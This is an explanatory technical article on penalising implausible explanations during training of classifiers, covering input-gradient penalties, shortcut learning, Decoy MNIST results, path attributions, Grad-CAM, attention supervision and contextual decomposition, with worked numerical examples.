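# Penalising Implausible Explanations During Training: Methods, Accuracy Costs and Effects on Interpretability

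## Background: explanations, plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation penalty is a term that engineers add to the loss, the measure of error that a machine-learning model minimises during training. The penalty grows as the explanation of a prediction departs from what someone judges acceptable. Typically, the model classifies photographs of animals, the explanation is a heatmap over the pixels, and the penalty rises when the heatmap highlights the background instead of the animal. Researchers have applied such penalties to images, text and tabular data. They hope the model will learn to base its predictions on the right evidence, but the penalty may improve only the explanation.

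### Training, attributions and rationales

A classifier takes an input, such as a film review, and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "positive" or "negative". Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. Training is a search for values of θ that make the loss small on examples whose correct labels people already know. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write the usual choice, cross-entropy, as

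$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_n \sum_k -y_{nk} \log f_\theta(X_n)_k$$

Here $f_\theta(X_n)_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to label k for example n, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The loss for each example is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to its correct label, which is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. An optimiser repeatedly computes how the total loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it.

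This sum does not measure how the model gets from input to output. Two settings of θ that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one relies on the adjectives in a review and the other on the day of the week.

An attribution scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a table column) by how much it mattered to a prediction. One of the simplest is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes slightly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) interprets large gradient values as marking the elements that would affect the prediction if changed. Other methods use the network's internal weights or fit a small linear model to its outputs on altered copies of the input.

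A rationale is the part of an input that a person, or a rule used in place of a person, marks as the reason for the correct label. In a film review, it might be the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who marks the suspicious lesions on a CT scan as well as recording the diagnosis.

### The general objective

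Training with an explanation penalty minimises a sum:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, define the second as the average, over the training examples, of $S(E(f_\theta, x), e)$. This expression and the λ in front of it contain the four choices that any such method has to make:

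- E is the explanation method, which produces an attribution for the model's prediction on input x. It has to be differentiable, because the optimiser must work out how the penalty changes with θ, and cheap enough to run throughout training. Ferreira and colleagues call it the guided technique, and call methods that serve only to check the result non-guided.
- e is the target, usually a rationale. The model needs it in training only.
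- S is the distance between attribution and target, for example the mean absolute difference.
- λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much the explanation counts against the prediction loss. At λ = 0 training is ordinary training.

Gao and colleagues add another term that needs no annotator and covers general properties any good explanation should have, such as highlighting only a few features.

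An invented example shows the effect of the weight. The review "Superb film, seen Tuesday" has the correct label "positive" and the rationale "superb", so the target is 1 for "superb" and 0 for the other words. Suppose only two settings of the parameters are available to the optimiser.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prediction loss | 0.105 | 0.223 |
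| Attribution to superb / film / seen / Tuesday | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Explanation penalty (mean absolute difference) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total at λ = 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.233 |
| Total at λ = 1 | 0.505 | 0.323 |

At λ = 0.1, A has the lower total loss because it predicts with more confidence, even though its explanation attributes most of the prediction to "Tuesday". At λ = 1, B has the lower total loss. The two losses are equal at a λ of about 0.39, where B's better explanation exactly offsets its worse prediction.

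### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whether setting B is an improvement depends on how good its attribution is, which can mean two different things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to humans and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

Suppose a model labels "Superb film, seen Tuesday" as positive based only on the word "Tuesday". Perhaps its training reviews came from a cinema with a popular Tuesday discount. Deleting "Tuesday" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.5, while deleting "superb" leaves it at 0.9. A heatmap that highlights "superb" is plausible but unfaithful, whereas one that highlights "Tuesday" is faithful but implausible to most readers.

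Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's explanation for predicting that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Plausibility also varies with the audience. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats it as dependent on the user's knowledge and biases. Work on explanation penalties mostly avoids this problem by measuring plausibility as agreement with annotated rationales.

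Faithfulness is harder to measure. Researchers can't observe a network's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies. A common one is erasure, which removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and checks whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating them remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a strict yes-or-no standard makes sense. An explanation simplifies, so it will misrepresent the model on some inputs, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Some papers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, but "surrogate fidelity" refers only to how closely a simple local model reproduces the outputs of the model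 it explains.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they argue, nobody can supply training labels for faithfulness. Human rationales are therefore targets for plausibility, which is what a penalty based on them directly optimises. Any effect the penalty has on faithfulness, or on what the model relies on, is indirect.

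### Shortcuts and shifted test data

The word "Tuesday" in the invented review is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the arrangement changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location rather than shape.

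This experiment uses both in-distribution and shifted test data, a distinction that recurs throughout the subject. In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental correlations. In shifted test data, some correlation, such as the one between corner and shape, has changed. A model that uses the shortcut and one that does the intended task both score well on in-distribution data, so accuracy on those data cannot distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and hospitals differed in how common pneumonia was among their patients.

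The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a correlation can be spurious even when it holds without exception. The training labels then contain no counterexample, so the prediction loss does not favour the intended feature over the shortcut. Information about which feature is intended has to come from another source, and a rationale is one candidate.

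### The pneumonia model and the case for a penalty

The standard motivating example comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the original account. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Ross and colleagues, who open their paper with this example, give the outcome as readmission to hospital instead of death. One of the models, a readable set of rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

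The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because the patients in those records had received the same care.

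Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and decided against using them on patients. A penalty on attributions seems well suited to this situation. A doctor marks the asthma column as one that should not matter, and training then discourages the network from responding to it.

Such a penalty would only partly fix the problem in this case. Asthma raises the risk from pneumonia, and a penalty that merely shrinks the model's response to zero would not teach the model that. Other features may be distorted in the same way. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and they suspected the same cause. The team knew several ways to repair the asthma fault, but they rejected the networks because they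 worried about faults they had not found, which a penalty on a named feature would not fix.

Caruana and colleagues instead built a model simple enough to read. It adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern too, but an expert can see the offending curve and delete or redraw it. On the pneumonia data it was no less accurate than the other methods they ran, including random forests. Explaining a model after training may reveal that it relies on "Tuesday", but leaves its parameters unchanged. An explanation penalty falls between these two approaches. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) describe it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the engineer keeps a flexible model and guides it during training towards evidence that the user has specified. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that interpretability by design is only a claim until someone tests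 it, and the same caution seems right for a model trained to have good explanations.

### Origins and names

The idea has two roots, one of which is the gradient penalty. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted small changes in the input to leave the output unchanged, so that a network would do better on new data. Their method adds the squared norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input to the loss, written in modern notation as $\lambda \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert^2$. This penalty treats every part of the input alike and uses no human judgement about which parts matter. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) date the penalty to a 1991 paper by the same pair and report several independent rediscoveries since.

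The other origin of these methods is the annotated rationale. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the phrases that supported each label in 1,800 film reviews. They made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. In a separate timing study, most annotators took roughly twice as long to mark both rationales and labels as to mark labels alone. The method constrains the classifier's output on edited texts and does not compute attributions.

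Ross and colleagues combined the two in 2017 by penalising input gradients only where an annotation marks the input as irrelevant. Later work has no agreed name for this approach. Ferreira and colleagues call it "explanation regularisation", Gao and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues call it "explanation-guided learning", and some papers use "attribution priors".

### The premise and three hopes

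Ross and colleagues base their method on the reasoning that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them agree with domain knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge.

The explanation method has to be accurate for the model that comes out of training. A method that is accurate on ordinary models may still fail on one that an optimiser has adjusted to make that method's output look right. In the Tuesday example, the optimiser can lower the penalty in two ways. It can make the prediction depend on "superb", or it can rearrange the computation so that the guided method no longer detects "Tuesday" while the prediction still depends on it. The penalty term does not distinguish between the two. The second is a realistic possibility, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in which researchers deliberately trained models to copy another model's predictions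 while producing different explanations.

The most practical hope for penalising implausible explanations is that it will improve accuracy. If the penalty weakens a model's reliance on a shortcut, accuracy should improve on shifted test data, but it may fall on in-distribution data, where the shortcut still helps. People also hope that the model will make its predictions for better reasons. Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" only if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. Testing this requires measuring how much the model relies on a feature, by changing or removing the feature and checking whether the output changes.

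The remaining hope is for explanations that people can understand and use, but improving only their plausibility could do harm. If a model still depends on "Tuesday", a reader may notice this from an ordinary heatmap that highlights the word, but not from one trained to highlight "superb" instead.

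## The input-gradient penalty, step by step

Ross and colleagues use a simple form of the general objective. The attribution is the input gradient, the target is zero wherever an annotator has marked the input as irrelevant, and the distance is the squared difference. Several later methods change only the attribution.

### The three terms of the loss

With $\hat y_{nk}$ for the probability that the model assigns to label k for example n, the loss is

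$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \sum_k -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is the explanation penalty. The annotation mask A has a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. An entry of 1 marks feature d as irrelevant to example n, and all other entries are 0. For each marked feature, the penalty adds the squared rate at which the summed log-probabilities change with that feature, while unmarked features add nothing. An unannotated example has a row of zeros and affects only the cross-entropy, so people can annotate just part of a dataset. If every entry is 1, the penalty applies to all input features alike, much as in Drucker and Le Cun's method.

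Each example has its own row because a feature may matter in one example and not in another. Ross and colleagues chose not to delete the marked features because human masks can be imprecise. With a soft penalty, a model can still use a wrongly marked feature if doing so lowers the prediction loss enough.

Summing the log-probabilities of all classes keeps the gradient informative when a model is almost certain of a label. In that case, a slight change to any input barely changes that label's probability, so the gradient of the probability is close to zero for every feature, including a shortcut, but the log-probabilities of the unlikely labels still change. Ross and colleagues report that penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone.

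The third term is standard weight decay, which keeps the parameters small and the model's function smooth. It does not depend on the mask. Ross and colleagues set β to 0.0001 throughout.

### Why the penalty shrinks gradients and does not enlarge them

An annotator who knows which pixels matter could ask for large gradients there instead of small gradients elsewhere. Ross and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, a relevant feature should often have a small gradient. If an input is far from the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the predicted label flips), slight changes won't alter its label, even if the model uses the right evidence. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas zero is an obvious target for an irrelevant feature.

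The penalty discourages the model from using the marked features, but it doesn't specify what the model should use instead. The prediction loss alone determines which unmarked features replace them. If the intended feature is the only good replacement, the model will probably learn it. If there is a second shortcut that nobody has marked, the model may learn that.

### A worked example

A logistic model with two input features shows what the penalty measures. Feature $x_1$ is real evidence and feature $x_2$ is a shortcut. The model computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and turns it into the probability of the positive label, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The other label has probability 1 − p. Since the derivative of log p with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-p)w_2$, and that of log(1 − p) is $-p\,w_2$, the sum is $(1-2p)\,w_2$. An annotator marks only $x_2$, so the penalty for one example is

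$$\big((1-2p)\,w_2\big)^2$$

Take an example with the input (1, 1) and a positive label, and compare three settings of the weights.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | p | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.28 | 0.376 |
| (1, 1) | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.58 | 0.185 |
| (3, 0) | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |

Without the penalty, (1, 2) and (3, 0) are equally good, because both give z = 3. Weight decay alone would favour (1, 2), whose squared weights sum to 5, compared with 9 for (3, 0). Any appreciable penalty favours (3, 0) instead. The penalty doesn't reduce accuracy here because the real feature is sufficient on its own. The middle row relies less on the shortcut than (1, 2), but its prediction is less confident. Its total loss is lower than that of (1, 2) at λ = 0.1, but would be higher at any λ below about 0.03.

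The formula also has a weakness at p = 0.5, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero and the penalty vanishes whatever the size of $w_2$. The weights (−2, 2) give z = 0 on this example, so the penalty is zero, yet lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0 would cut p from 0.5 to 0.12. The gradient of the probability, $p(1-p)w_2$, is in fact largest at p = 0.5. With K classes, the factor for each class becomes $1 - K\hat y_k$, so the penalty also vanishes when the model assigns every label the same probability. Cross-entropy normally drives predictions away from this point, but the penalty alone does not discourage a model from predicting equal probabilities for every example.

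### A gradient of a gradient

Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters. Here the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, so the optimiser has to differentiate twice. The software runs the model forward to get its probabilities, then works backwards to get the input gradient. It keeps a record of that backward calculation, forms the penalty from the result, and works backwards again through the whole record to find how the penalty changes with each parameter. Drucker and Le Cun's method is called double backpropagation because of this second pass.

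In the logistic example at weights (1, 2), the penalty rises at a rate of 3.93 as $w_2$ increases and 0.65 as $w_1$ increases. It rises with $w_1$ because a larger $w_1$ makes the model more confident, which increases the factor $(1-2p)^2$. Cross-entropy falls at a rate of 0.047 as either weight increases. At λ = 0.1, the total loss therefore rises at a rate of 0.346 with $w_2$ and 0.018 with $w_1$, so one training step lowers both weights, but it lowers the shortcut's weight, $w_2$, about 19 times as much as the real feature's weight, $w_1$.

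The extra pass slows training. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found that training with this penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training on a set of skin images. The alternatives available in 2017 were much slower. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. On images of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues found that LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. A penalty needs a fresh explanation of every annotated example on each pass through the data, so a method that takes seconds per explanation is too slow.

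### Choosing the penalty weight

Engineers usually choose a setting such as λ by picking the value that gives the best accuracy on validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because the best-scoring value may be one that lets the network keep using the shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ until the cross-entropy and the weighted penalty are roughly equal in size at the start of training. In most of their experiments this meant λ = 1000. That value is specific to their experiments, because the size of a gradient depends on the scale of the inputs and on the network.

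When they checked this rule, test accuracy was highest where the two terms matched, and a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference. A much larger λ made the cross-entropy negligible, and the model did no better than random guessing. Ross's (2018) master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, which extends the work, describes a related fault in a two-dimensional example with the penalty on all inputs. When the penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy, training drove the model's gradients to zero in certain regions, usually near the edges of the training data.

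The method may be less tolerant of a badly chosen λ on harder problems. Heo and colleagues built a harder version of the digit task described below, and their tuned model reached 72.5% accuracy on it. In a separate sensitivity check, accuracy was 39.2% at λ = 5 and 50.1% at λ = 100. They also did their tuning on validation images in which the shortcut no longer matched the label, so the same tuning isn't possible without such images.

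### Switching rules in toy images

Ross and colleagues ran all their experiments on a small network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. The first dataset consists of 5×5-pixel images with four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A model can therefore classify every image correctly using either rule.

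With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule from every random starting point. When the mask marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule instead. This took around 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. The change between rules was gradual, with the network using a mixture of the two over a wide range of settings.

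Both rules also hold in the test images, so accuracy can't show which one the network is using. The evidence that it switched rules is that the largest input gradients moved, but the penalty acts directly on those gradients. On its own, the experiment is good evidence of how few annotations it takes to move the explanation, but weaker evidence of what the network relies on.

With the same images, a mask can reduce the amount of training data needed. When the mask marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking only the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy when the training set was small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

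### Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues used two further datasets to test behaviour directly. For Iris-Cancer, they took 100 records from a breast cancer dataset, 50 from each class, and added to each the measurements of an iris flower whose species always corresponded to the cancer class. The four flower columns are the shortcut, and the 30 medical columns are the intended evidence. Over 350 random divisions into training and test data, the ordinary network averaged 92% test accuracy. Removing the flower columns from the test data reduced this to 81%. Networks trained with a penalty on those columns had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them. The penalty therefore worked by a test of reliance that does not depend on any attribution method.

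Decoy MNIST adds a shortcut to a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has a four-by-four-pixel grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The network scored 96% on the original test images. Trained on the decoy version, it scored 99.6% on its training images but only 55% on the test images. With the penalty's mask over the squares, test accuracy returned to the 96% level. The network could not have reached that level if it still depended much on the shade, because the shade is random in the test images.

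Other groups have since repeated the experiment with their own networks and variants. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) used both digits and a clothing version, Decoy Fashion-MNIST. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) averaged accuracy over groups of test images. Heo and colleagues used a much larger decoy, which fills half of each image and randomly swaps places with the digit.

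| Experiment | Test accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, Decoy MNIST | 55% | about 96% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, Decoy MNIST | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, Decoy Fashion-MNIST | 58.3% | 89.4% |
| Ghitu and colleagues, Decoy MNIST | 63.9% | 92.2% |
| Heo and colleagues, half-image decoy | 15.1% | 72.5% |

The penalty helped in every experiment. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the penalised networks did as well as networks that had never seen a decoy, and a few dozen annotated images were enough. However, average accuracy can hide poor results on some groups of images. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 85.4%, still well below the average. The penalty also left much of the harm from the half-image decoy uncorrected.

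It is less certain how much the masks contributed to this result. Ghitu and colleagues found that the method's accuracy on Decoy MNIST depended heavily on the strength of weight decay and hardly at all on the share of images with masks. Weight decay alone cannot explain the original result, because Ross and colleagues used the same β with and without the penalty. Decoy MNIST also favours any such method, because the researchers placed the squares themselves and so had exact masks for a single known shortcut, and the digit alone was enough to identify the label. Friedrich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy on real photographs of skin lesions.

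### Finding another explanation without annotations

Sometimes nobody knows which features are shortcuts. For this case Ross and colleagues propose a procedure, find-another-explanation, that builds the mask from the model's own gradients. It starts with ordinary training, which gives a first model $\theta_0$. The procedure then marks the features that mattered most to that model, trains a second model with a penalty on them, and repeats:

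$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_1 = M_c[f_X \mid \theta_0], \qquad A_2 = M_c[f_X \mid \theta_1] \cup A_1, \;\dots$$

Here $f_X \mid \theta_0$ is the first model's input gradients on the training set. $M_c$ marks every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest gradient for that example. Ross and colleagues often used c = 0.67, which marked 2–5% of features. Because each new mask includes the previous ones, each later model has to rely on evidence that the earlier models did not depend on.

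The procedure stops when accuracy drops, the explanations stop changing, or they change only after a large increase in λ. Ross and colleagues took any of these signs to mean that the procedure had covered the space of possible models. In his thesis, Ross weakens this to "may have". An expert then inspects the models and chooses the one with the best reasons for its predictions. The number of accurate models roughly indicates how much redundant evidence the dataset contains, and examples on which the models disagree are good candidates for closer review.

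On the toy images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected if only two rules exist. However, Ross and colleagues warn that its accuracy may be misleading because they had to raise λ to a million to produce it. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied on the flower columns, and later ones did worse on the training data but better on the test data. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the original accuracy, but by the last repetition the network had begun to use the grey squares again on some images. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from model to model. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

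This method removes the need to annotate data before training, but an expert must still choose the model with the right reasons afterwards. Accuracy on data like the training data will not identify that model, and the Decoy MNIST run shows that later models are not always better than earlier ones.

The procedure can also stop too soon. Ross gives the example of two-dimensional data with one class in the upper right quadrant and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate alone separates the classes, so the procedure should find two quite different models. But the first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates everywhere. The mask then covers both coordinates for every input, so the next model gets a uniform penalty and has no unpenalised feature to switch to. To fix this, Ross trains several models at once and penalises the squared cosine similarity between their input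 gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. In the example, this produces one model with a vertical boundary and another with a horizontal one.

### Limits of the method

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients are hard to read, and masks hard to draw, when individual features mean nothing to a person, as with a single pixel or one component of a word vector. A mask can cover a grey square that stays within known pixels, but a mask for "the style of the photograph" is much harder to draw. Ross adds in the thesis that people often cannot express what they want in terms of input features at all.

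Gradients can also be zero far from the decision boundary, so they don't always identify the part of an input that people would call important. A gradient describes how the model responds to very small changes around one input, and Ross and colleagues' claim that gradients are necessarily faithful to the model is true only in that sense. Heo and colleagues show that a model can have zero gradients for a shortcut at every training example and still depend on it elsewhere.

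Finally, the penalty can reduce a model's response to a feature, but cannot require the response to be positive or negative. The asthma column in the pneumonia data would need a penalty that can do this. Ross and colleagues list such a penalty among the possible extensions, along with masks that use graded values instead of zeros and ones.

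## Which explanation method the penalty acts on

Most later penalties keep the structure of the input-gradient loss but act on a different attribution. That attribution must still be differentiable and require little compute. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, excluded non-differentiable methods when they compared guided methods on everyday photographs. The attribution must also be informative about the model. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, warn that penalising an unfaithful attribution may keep training from converging.

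Ferreira and colleagues call an explanation method local if it uses a single layer, and global if it uses all or most of the layers between input and output. Input gradients are global. Local methods can take less compute, but a penalty on one layer does not directly constrain the others. In their experiments, a text classifier could satisfy such a penalty with little change in its other attributions.

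### Path methods

An important feature can have a zero gradient because of saturation. Suppose a model's score rises with a feature x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. A penalty on input gradients misses any shortcut that is saturated in this way.

Path methods avoid the problem by measuring the gradient along a line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The best known is integrated gradients:

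$$\text{IntGrad}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between the scores at 2 and at 0. In general, the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference, a property called completeness.

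Integrated gradients are awkward to train with. Someone has to choose the reference, and if it is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. The integral also takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, cite earlier work in which it made training up to 30 times slower. Their alternative, expected gradients, draws the reference at random from the training data D and the position α at random from the line:

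$$\text{ExpectedGradients}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Erion and colleagues found that estimating the average from one sample per input was enough during training. This adds one gradient computation per step, and other inputs in the same batch can serve as references. A single sample is a poor estimate. In the example it gives either 2 or 0, and only the average over many steps gives the correct value of 1. This averaging is exact only for a penalty proportional to the attribution. A squared penalty on single samples averages 2 here instead of 1, because it also penalises variation in the gradient along the line.

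Erion and colleagues compared attribution methods on 18 synthetic tests of whether a method finds the features that matter. On one typical test, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random scores 0.03. But this test measures how well a method finds features that push the output up, and a plain gradient doesn't contain that information. On a test that uses only the size of each attribution, the scores were 0.91, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.59, in the same order. A penalty that pushes attributions towards zero doesn't use their sign, so the smaller gap is probably the relevant one. Erion and colleagues mostly used expected gradients for penalties on smoothness and sparsity, which need no annotations.

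Changing the network can also reduce the computation needed. Rao and colleagues used a type of network that yields exact integrated gradients in one backward pass, and also B-cos networks, which are designed to provide each pixel's contribution. This approach limits engineers' choice of architecture.

*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* describes ISNet, a network whose training penalises a different global attribution, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method distributes the network's output backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. The resulting heatmap combines the abstract features of late layers with the spatial detail of early ones.

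### Grad-CAM and attention weights

Grad-CAM is a common choice for convolutional networks, which process images through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last such layer produces a coarse map, $U_c$, of where it responded. Grad-CAM computes the average gradient of the class score with respect to each map, $\alpha_c$, and adds the maps together with these weights:

$$\text{GradCAM} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c\, U_c\Big)$$

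Grad-CAM applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It is fast because the computation only has to go back as far as the last convolutional layer. Friedrich and colleagues trained a small network on Decoy MNIST in 96 seconds without a penalty, 291 seconds with a penalty on Grad-CAM and 492 seconds with one on input gradients.

The Grad-CAM map is much coarser than the image and must be enlarged to match it, so it cannot show precisely which pixels mattered. Because of the ReLU, a penalty on Grad-CAM also ignores background that counts against a class. A location in the last layer can carry information from a wide area of the image, so a high score over the animal does not guarantee that the evidence came from the animal's pixels. Rao and colleagues therefore treat the choice of layer, which they call guidance depth, as a separate decision, and tested attributions at the input,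 in intermediate layers and at the final layer.

In text models, the counterpart is attention. A transformer, the usual architecture for language, computes weights that determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word. The model computes these weights anyway, so penalising them adds almost no computation. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a model to put more attention on words from human explanations. But evidence conflicts on whether attention weights are useful as explanations. The weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, and by the top layer each word's vector already contains information from other words. Attention rollout, a global version, combines the weights of all layers. Attention, rollout and input × gradient (the input gradient multiplied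 by the input) took little enough computation for Ferreira and colleagues to use them in training, but they used the more elaborate global methods only to check the results.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, wanted to penalise groups of features and the interactions within them. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), starts from the logits g(x), the raw class scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. For a chosen group of features S, such as the pixels of a coloured patch, contextual decomposition splits the logits into two parts:

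$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

The first part, β, is the group's contribution, and γ is everything else. At the input, β holds the group's values and γ holds the rest. The split then passes through the network layer by layer, and each type of layer has its own rule for dividing its output.

For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(p − 2l), where p = 3 measures a patch and l = 1 measures a skin lesion. Before the ReLU, the patch's part is 3 and the lesion's part is −2. One possible rule applies the ReLU to the patch's part alone, giving β = 3, and assigns the remainder to γ, which is −2 because the unit's output is 1. Deleting the patch would lower the output only from 1 to 0, so β does not measure the effect of deletion. The value of β depends on the rules for dividing each layer.

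The full loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_c -y_{ic}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

where c runs over classes and $e_{i,S}$ is the target for group S in example i, usually zero. Before the comparison, a softmax puts the scores on the scale of probabilities.

The main practical argument for CDEP is that it uses less memory than a gradient penalty. Rieger and colleagues say that penalising gradients requires a second backward pass, which more than doubles the memory needed for training. Contextual decomposition needs only forward calculations, followed by one ordinary backward pass. If the early layers of a pre-trained network stay fixed, the software can skip computing their gradients.

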